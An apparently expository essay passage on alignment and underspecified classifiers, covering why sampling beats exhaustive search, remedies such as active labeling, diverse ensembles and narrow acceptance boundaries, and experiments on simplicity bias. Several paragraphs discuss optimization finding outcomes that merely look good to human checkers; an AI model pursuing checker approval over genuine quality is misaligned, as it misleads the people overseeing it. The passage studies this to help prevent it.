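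The arithmetic from the two orchards explains why sampling is safer. If a machine draws n typical objects and keeps the one with the highest score, no object can be more than n times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw, because it must first be among the n. If the classifier is wrong about one typical object in 1,000, a single sample is an error 0.1 per cent of the time, and the best of ten is an error at most 1 per cent of the time. For the best of 1,000, the limit is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. A search through every possible object has no such limit.

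Defenders of the original argument answer that sampling gives up much of what people want from a powerful machine, since a typical essay isn't excellent and a plan to cure a disease may have to be unlike any earlier plan. They add that better labels wouldn't remove the problem, because a search for outcomes that human judges rate highly can find ones that only look good to them. Both sides seem right, but about different uses. Sampling with a little selection keeps most of the guarantee on tasks that resemble what people already do, but when a task needs something new, it either fails to produce it or loses the guarantee.

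### Three remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to ask for labels where consistent classifiers disagree. The learner lists classifiers that fit the training data, finds an object they label differently, asks a person for the correct label, and removes the classifiers that got it wrong. If the grower considers only the four rules that ignore colour and size, testing one soft fruit and one hard fruit from the new orchard is enough. If all 256 rules are on the list, the grower has to test all eight untested kinds. The method therefore works only with an inductive bias that keeps the list short, and it fails if the correct rule isn't on the list. It also needs someone who knows the answer, so it can't be used for borderline cases that people haven't settled yet.

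Someone who trains a single network has no others to compare it with, so another approach is to deliberately train several that differ. Training them independently isn't enough. Shah and colleagues tried this, and the combined networks still ignored every complex feature. One way to force a difference is to collect unlabelled cases in which the features conflict, such as a zero above a truck. The first network trains as usual and learns the digits. The second must also fit the training data, but is penalized whenever it agrees with the first on the conflicting cases, so it has to label them by the photograph. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a collection of models to find patterns that simplicity bias normally hides, then picked one to use.

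Choosing among the classifiers requires information that the training data don't contain. A single label for a zero above a truck would be enough, so this approach works best combined with the first. It requires extra training and conflicting cases, which the designers may not have thought of. There may also be many ways for classifiers to differ, most of them useless. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that existing methods for avoiding shortcuts tend to miss the intended feature and often reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. Some also require people to identify the shortcut and mark the examples that contain it.

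The most cautious remedy is to accept only cases within a narrow boundary around the known positives. For the grower, this means accepting only soft fruits from the old orchard. All 256 consistent classifiers label those fruits ripe, so if any of them is correct, the grower will never sell an unripe fruit, whichever orchard supplies it. Blumer and colleagues' learner for "medium build" has the same advantage. Its rectangle always lies inside the correct one, so everyone it accepts has a medium build. Unlike the general bounds, this guarantee still holds when new cases come from a different source.

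The drawback is that the grower throws away every ripe fruit from the new orchard. A machine with a similarly narrow definition of "good" would reject any improvement that didn't closely resemble something people had already approved. The guarantee also depends on recording the right features. A shop dummy of suitable height and weight would fall inside the rectangle, because the features don't include whether the object is alive. Adding more features reduces this risk but narrows the boundary further, until the classifier accepts only the training examples.

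### What would settle the question

To test whether a simplicity bias picks the intended category, researchers need cases that the intended category and its rivals classify differently. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, creates such cases. During training, each task appears with an irrelevant visual cue. In the test, the researchers pair the cues with different tasks and record how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. This "shortcut rate" distinguishes a robot that has learned the wrong rule from one that attempts the right task but performs it badly.

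Researchers could apply the same design to many pairs of categories that fit the same training data. They would first measure the complexity of each category, and include pairs in which the intended category is simpler and pairs in which it is more complex. They would then vary how strongly the networks prefer simplicity, as Mingard and colleagues did, and test the networks on cases where the two categories conflict. If a stronger preference led networks to the simpler category whether or not it was the intended one, the preference would help only when people wanted the simpler category. To find out how often they do, researchers would have to take the pairs from real data sets, because experimenters design planted shortcuts to be simple.

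One close rival to "good" is "what the person checking my answers will approve of". An experimenter could separate the two by giving one group of checkers reports that leave out a serious harm and giving a second group all the facts. If the second group largely agreed with one another, their verdicts would be the best available labels for "good", and the first group's verdicts would be the labels for the rival. A classifier trained only on cases where the two groups agreed would have to match one group or the other where they disagreed.

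Even a classifier that followed the informed group might give high scores to some outcomes that informed people would reject. To test this, the experimenter would also need to have a program search for the outcomes that the classifier scored highest, show them to informed people, and see whether their approval fell as the search went on.
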